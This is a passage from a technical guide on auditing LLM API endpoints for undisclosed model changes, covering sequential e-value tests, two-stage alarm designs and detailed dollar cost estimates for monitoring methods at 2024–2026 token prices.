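An auditor who publishes a list of changed endpoints may care more about what share of the list is wrong. The e-BH procedure, which Ramdas and Wang cover, keeps the expected share at or below α. The auditor ranks the K endpoints by e-value and lists the top k, where k is the largest number for which all k have e-values of at least K/(kα). With 53 endpoints and α = 0.05, one endpoint needs an e-value of 1,060 to be listed on its own, but eight together need only 133 each. The e-values may depend on each other in any way, which is useful when several endpoints share a provider's hardware.

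An auditor who only needs to know whether anything has changed can combine the bets. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) analyses a test that multiplies the wealth from all the streams. This works well when a provider updates many endpoints at once. If only one has changed, losing bets on the others can cancel its gains, so averaging the wealth is safer.

### A cheap alarm followed by a larger test

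A customer can avoid most of the cost of the larger test on their own prompts by running it only after a cheap hourly check raises an alarm. That check can use border inputs or log probabilities.

Suppose the hourly check uses 15 replies at α = 0.01, and each alarm triggers a test with 250 new replies, also at α = 0.01. On an unchanged endpoint, a year looks like this:

| Design | Replies per year | False reports per year |
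| :- | :- | :- |
| Hourly check alone | 131,400 | 88 |
| Hourly check, then confirming test | about 153,000 | 0.9 |
| Large test every hour | 2.19 million | 88 |

The second stage requires 17% more replies and removes 99% of the false reports, but it also makes missing a real change more likely. If each stage has 90% power, the two together have 81%. The next check, an hour later, may still detect a lasting change, although repeated checks aren't independent if they share a reference sample.

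The two tests' false-alarm rates multiply only if the second test leaves out the replies that caused the alarm. The second test also needs new reference replies, because the same unlucky reference sample could cause both the alarm and its confirmation. For a closed model, the auditor must therefore collect a second reference sample at the start and save it until an alarm occurs.

With e-values, the auditor can keep the earlier evidence. Ramdas and Wang show that an auditor can stop one betting game, start another on new data, and multiply the final wealth from each, even if the second game was designed after seeing the first result. If the first game ended with a wealth of 4, the second needs to reach only 5 for the product to reach 20. This works only if the wealth counts every bet since monitoring began. A CUSUM score can't be used this way because each reset erases earlier losses.

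Ideally, the two stages should react to different things, because a confirming test that is as sensitive to hardware as border inputs are will confirm every change of graphics card. The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suits the second stage better when the auditor has a local copy of the model. It adjusts for small differences in effective temperature, then counts the replies that remain very unlikely under the true model. It sets its threshold from a range of legitimate server configurations. Using a few hundred requests, it met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints tested and detected a substitute that received 10% of requests.

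The auditor should start the confirming test immediately after an alarm. A fault that lasts an hour may be over before a later test begins, and that test will then correctly find nothing. The auditor should also keep the replies that triggered unconfirmed alarms. If these alarms recur at busy times of day, the endpoint may have an intermittent fault that a single confirming test is unlikely to catch.

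## Pricing an audit in dollars

Providers quote separate prices for input and output tokens, usually per million. If every request has t_in input tokens and t_out output tokens, the auditor pays

cost = (reference replies + search requests + checks × N) × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out),

where p_in and p_out are the prices per token. If the reference replies, the prompt search and the checks use requests of different lengths, the auditor prices each part separately and adds them up. An auditor with a local copy of the model pays for computing time instead of reference replies.

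For example, an audit might send 250 requests, each with 70 input tokens and 50 output tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, it costs 250 × (70 × $2 + 50 × $8) / 1,000,000, or about 14 cents.

### What the 2024 audits cost

The most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues audited was Azure's Llama-3 70B. They estimated that one test there cost $0.14 with the Wikipedia prompts, $0.83 with HumanEval and $0.93 with UltraChat. On the cheapest, Fireworks AI's Llama-3 8B, all three tests together cost less than $0.02. The HumanEval and UltraChat tests cost more mainly because their replies were longer. Each used 200 replies of up to 250 tokens, while the Wikipedia test used 250 replies of up to 50 tokens.

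These prices are for a single test, but the audit repeated the test ten times to reach each verdict. For these repetitions, the researchers aimed to collect 250 replies per prompt from every endpoint, 25 times what one test uses. By the same arithmetic, the full collection for Azure's endpoint, the most expensive in the study, would cost about $3.50 for Wikipedia, $21 for HumanEval and $23 for UltraChat, or less than $50 in total.

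### Why the published yearly figures are not comparable

Chauvin and colleagues put the yearly cost of hourly monitoring at $332 for the 100 MMLU questions, $146 for the Hamming MMD test and $0.14 for logprob tracking. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later gave $2.20 for border inputs. All four figures use a GPT-4.1 price of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page lists $2 and $8, which lowers every figure by a third.

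A larger problem is that the published $146 a year doesn't pay for a complete test every hour. A complete Hamming test in the 2025 comparison used 29,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, counting ten replies per prompt on each side. At $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, that costs $0.33, or about $2,900 a year if run hourly. The published figure is a twentieth of this because it covers only one reply per prompt per hour, so collecting the ten replies for one detection sample takes ten hours. The figures for MMLU and logprob tracking are calculated the same way.

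The $2.20 for border inputs, by contrast, covers a complete 15-request check every hour. The table compares the four methods on the same basis. "Reference kept" means that the auditor buys the reference sample once and buys only a new detection sample for each check.

| Method | Published, per year | Complete hourly check, reference kept | Complete hourly check, both samples redrawn | Reference kept, at OpenAI's list price |
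| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 MMLU questions | $332 | $3,320 | $6,640 | $2,200 |
| Hamming MMD test | $146 | $1,460 | $2,920 | $970 |
| Logprob tracking | $0.14 | $1.40 | $2.80 | $0.95 |
| Border inputs | $2.20 | $2.20 | $39 | $1.50 |

For complete checks, border inputs cost about 1.5 times as much as logprob tracking, so an auditor who can use either method has little reason to choose on price. The published figures make the ratio look like about 16. The claim that logprob tracking is a thousand times cheaper than the Hamming test still holds, because both of those figures assume one reply per prompt per hour.

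Requesting one reply an hour is a reasonable way to monitor an endpoint, and Chauvin and colleagues tracked their live endpoints this way. They collected more than 1.7 million responses from 189 endpoints over four months. If every endpoint had charged GPT-4.1's list price for 7 input tokens and 1 output token per response, the study would have cost less than $40. The drawback is that a change takes hours to show up in the averages.

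Benchmarks are much more expensive to repeat. The project daily-bench, which Jacob Phillips started in 2025, ran a version of the HELM Lite benchmark on five models four times a day. This cost $5 a day, or 25 cents per run. The project stopped after 40 days, and Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the expense, although the total was only about $200. At the same price per run, checking a single model hourly would cost $2,190 a year, which is in the same range as the complete MMLU check.

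### Tokens the auditor pays for but doesn't use

The simplest estimate counts the tokens in the prompt and the tokens the test needs from the reply. The bill usually includes others.

The chat template, the markers that the provider's software wraps around each message, can count as input. The $2.20 figure for border inputs implies fewer than two input tokens per request, too few to include a template. For live endpoints, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues estimated $0.52 a year at average prices of $0.38 and $1.20 per million tokens, which implies about seven input tokens per request. With seven, border inputs at GPT-4.1's list price cost $2.90 a year instead of $1.50. The template adds little to the cost of a 70-token prompt, but it can double the cost of a one-token prompt.

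Requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter must allow at least 16 output tokens. If the model uses all 16, the yearly cost of border inputs rises from $2.90 to about $19. The auditor could avoid the extra charge by using OpenAI's own API, provided the customer uses it too.

Some models return nothing when the output limit is too low, so Leshin and colleagues allow about ten tokens per reply, though they need only the first. Each of their fingerprints takes 800 requests. With 20-token prompts (an assumed length) and the average live prices above, a fingerprint every four hours would cost about $15 a year with one-token replies and $34 with ten-token replies.

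When a model writes a chain of thought before its answer, the provider bills those reasoning tokens as output, whether or not the customer sees them. They can change the bill more than any other item. The table assumes 500 reasoning tokens per reply and uses the price of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI listed in late September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

| Request | Without reasoning | With 500 reasoning tokens | Increase |
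| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 150 tokens in, 250 out | $0.0140 | $0.0390 | 3 times |
| 70 tokens in, 50 out | $0.0032 | $0.0282 | 9 times |
| 7 tokens in, 1 out | $0.00012 | $0.0251 | 209 times |

Reasoning affects the cheapest designs most, because their savings come from one-token replies. A year of hourly checks with 15 one-token requests would cost about $16 on GPT-6 Astra without reasoning and $3,300 with it, even if the endpoint had usable border inputs.

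Whether the auditor can avoid paying for reasoning tokens depends on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and no way to switch reasoning off. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also could not switch it off on some endpoints, including some Qwen3 ones that gave no visible output until the reasoning budget reached 256 tokens. At their average live prices, 256 extra output tokens per request would raise the yearly cost from about $0.50 to $41.

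The figure of 500 is an assumption, and the true number varies with the prompt and the effort level. About 20 pilot requests are enough for a rough estimate, since APIs generally report how many tokens each request used. Setting the effort to low reduces the bill, but the result then applies to the model at low effort, not at the high effort some customers' software uses.

### Three audits at 2026 prices

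These plans apply the formula to three common purposes: a one-off check of whether an open-weight endpoint serves a quantized model, hourly monitoring of a cheap closed endpoint, and a monthly test of a frontier closed model.

| | One-off quantization check | Hourly monitoring | Monthly test |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Endpoint | Open-weight model at average prices | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-6 Astra |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $0.38 and $1.20 | $0.10 and $0.40 | $10 and $50 |
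| Method | Hamming MMD test on characters | Logprob tracking | Hamming MMD test on characters |
| Prompts, m | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Samples per prompt, n | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| API replies per check, N | 1,250 | 10 | 250 |
| Input tokens per request | 70 | 7 | 70 |
| Output tokens per request | 50 | 1 | 550, including 500 for reasoning |
| API cost of one check | $0.11 | $0.00001 | $7.05 |
| API cost of the first year | $0.11 | $0.10 | $120, including the reference sample |
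| Change it can catch | 4-bit or 8-bit weights, on some models | Light fine-tuning and other small changes to the weights | Replacement by a clearly different model |

Hosts of open-weight models charge very different prices, so the first plan uses the average price that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues reported for the inexpensive endpoints they monitored in early 2026. An auditor should replace that average with the price of the endpoint being audited. The other prices come from OpenAI's pages.

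The plan for the quantization check uses 50 replies per prompt because ten are often too few when the API returns only text, as the earlier results for Llama-3 8B showed. Statistical power varies so much between models that the auditor should simulate the plan on the model to be checked.

At these prices, the auditor has little reason to economise on API replies. Quadrupling the sample to 5,000 replies would cost 43 cents. If the simulation shows that power is low, the auditor can buy more replies, until the test starts to detect harmless differences between the two deployments.

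According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 nano* page, the model answers without a reasoning step, and Chauvin and colleagues found that the GPT-4.1 series returned log probabilities. Running the complete check every hour for a year takes 87,600 requests and costs about 10 cents. The evidence for the check's sensitivity comes from small open-weight models, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat those experiments on GPT-4.1 nano.

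If the endpoint returned only text, monitoring it with border inputs would cost 14 cents a year, and finding those inputs with a search of 1,500 requests would add well under a cent. GPT-6 Luna costs nearly the same per token as GPT-4.1 nano, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. But if each Luna reply used 500 reasoning tokens, ten requests an hour would cost $22 a year.

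In the two-stage design described earlier, the confirming tests add only 17% to the number of replies on an unchanged endpoint, but each confirming request is more than 20 times as expensive as a request in the hourly check because its prompt and reply are longer. At the average live prices, confirmation would add about $1.90 to an annual bill of $0.52. Lowering α for the hourly check would save more than shortening its prompts.

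Each monthly check of GPT-6 Astra costs $7.05, of which $6.25 pays for reasoning. Twelve checks cost about $85. The plan also sets aside $35 for a reference sample of 50 replies per prompt, because the auditor can't buy more replies from the old model after a change.

In the 2024 simulations, ten replies per prompt were usually enough for the Hamming test on characters to detect a switch to an unrelated model, but the test was less reliable within a model family. A provider trying to save money would probably substitute a smaller model from the same family, so the ten-reply version of this plan is weakest at detecting the change that may matter most to customers. Collecting 50 replies per prompt would help, but would cost $35 per check, or about $420 a year, excluding the reference sample. It is unknown how well either version would detect a quantized or lightly fine-tuned GPT-6 Astra.

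Shorter prompts hardly reduce the cost. Asking five simple-choice questions 50 times each, as in the relay audit described earlier, would cost $6.39 per check, assuming 30 input tokens, 5 visible output tokens and the same 500 reasoning tokens per request. That method also stored 1,000 reference replies per question, which would cost about $128 on GPT-6 Astra, more than the cost of a year of monthly checks. The obvious way to save money would be to collect fewer reference replies, after simulating how much accuracy that would lose.

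### Local computing and waiting time

The quantization check needs a reference sample from a local copy of the model. This estimate assumes that a rented graphics card costs $2 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model. Both are round numbers, and a large model would need several cards. The 1,250 reference replies contain up to 62,500 tokens, which take about a minute to generate and cost less than 4 cents.

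Planning the test properly takes far more computing. For their simulations, Gao and colleagues generated 15,000 replies per prompt from the full-precision model and 5,000 from each altered version. With 25 prompts, one reference model and two quantized copies, this comes to about 31 million tokens. On the same assumptions, generating them would take almost nine hours and cost about $17, roughly 160 times the API bill. An auditor can generate fewer replies and reuse them in later audits of the same model at other providers. For a one-off audit, though, the local computing still costs much more than the API calls, and an engineer's time to set it up probably costs more than either.

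Rate limits delay an audit more than they raise its price. On OpenRouter, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that requests rejected for exceeding the limit were free, so they waited and tried again. Gao and colleagues aimed to collect each endpoint's replies within 24 hours, but rate limits and failed requests sometimes prevented this. Their replies to Wikipedia prompts from Groq's Llama-3 70B endpoint date from July 4 to August 13, 2024. If a provider changes the model during such a period, the sample contains replies from both versions, which makes the change harder to detect and date.

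Before settling on a plan, the auditor should divide N by the permitted number of requests per minute to see how long the audit will take. With a limit of 10 a minute, 15 requests take less than two minutes, 250 take 25 minutes, and 1,250 take more than two hours, which rules out running an audit of that size every hour, whatever the budget.

### When a discount changes what is being tested

OpenAI sells the same model name at several prices. Its Batch and Flex services cost half the standard rate, and Fast mode costs twice the standard rate. According to OpenAI, Batch runs jobs asynchronously over 24 hours, while Flex is slower and sometimes unavailable. Either would cut the monthly test of GPT-6 Astra from $7.05 to about $3.50.

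Auditing through the discounted Batch service is reliable only if the customer uses that service too. A provider can run delayed jobs on different machines, in larger batches or with different software, and each of these can alter the replies. It could also update one service before the other. A test of the Batch service may therefore miss a change to the standard endpoint, or flag one that standard customers never see. Comparing a standard reference sample with a Batch sample is worse, because any lasting difference between the services will look like a change in the model.

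The provider can process a Batch job at any time within 24 hours, so the job may miss a fault that lasts an afternoon. Flex requests may fail more often when the servers are busy, which would leave the auditor with a sample mostly from quiet periods.

An auditor can run a model equality test to check whether two services currently agree. For GPT-6 Astra, comparing 250 standard replies with 250 Batch replies would cost about $10.60. Passing this test would not justify using Batch for the whole year, because that would save only about $42 and the services could diverge the following week. Batch is more useful for preparation, such as estimating how many reasoning tokens a prompt uses. It is poorly suited to searching for border inputs, because these depend heavily on how the provider runs the model.

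If a customer's software uses Fast mode, the test should use it too, which raises the price to $14.10 per check. OpenAI also charges 10% more for regional processing of recent models, and a customer who relies on a regional endpoint should pay the extra to test it.

With prompt caching, the provider stores its work on the input and reuses it, but still generates a new reply. OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for cached GPT-6 Astra input instead of $10, and $12.50 for input it writes to the cache. Input makes up only 2.5% of the monthly test's bill, so caching would save at most about 2%, and it may not apply to such short prompts.

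Prompt caching matters more when the auditor includes the customer's own system prompt. A 5,000-token system prompt would add 1.25 million input tokens over 250 requests, at a cost of $12.50. If every request after the first reused the cached prompt, the added cost would be about $1.31. The auditor should send the first request alone and wait for it to finish, because the provider might charge full price for each request sent at the same moment. Caching does not change what the test measures if the customer's normal requests also use the cache.

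Providers could also hide a change from a monitor by returning stored results. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider could store log probabilities for short prompts but would run out of memory for long ones. An auditor could respond by using longer prompts, which cost more. At GPT-4.1's list price, sending a 33-token prompt, the longest they tested, once an hour would cost about 65 cents a year, compared with 9 cents for the letter "x".
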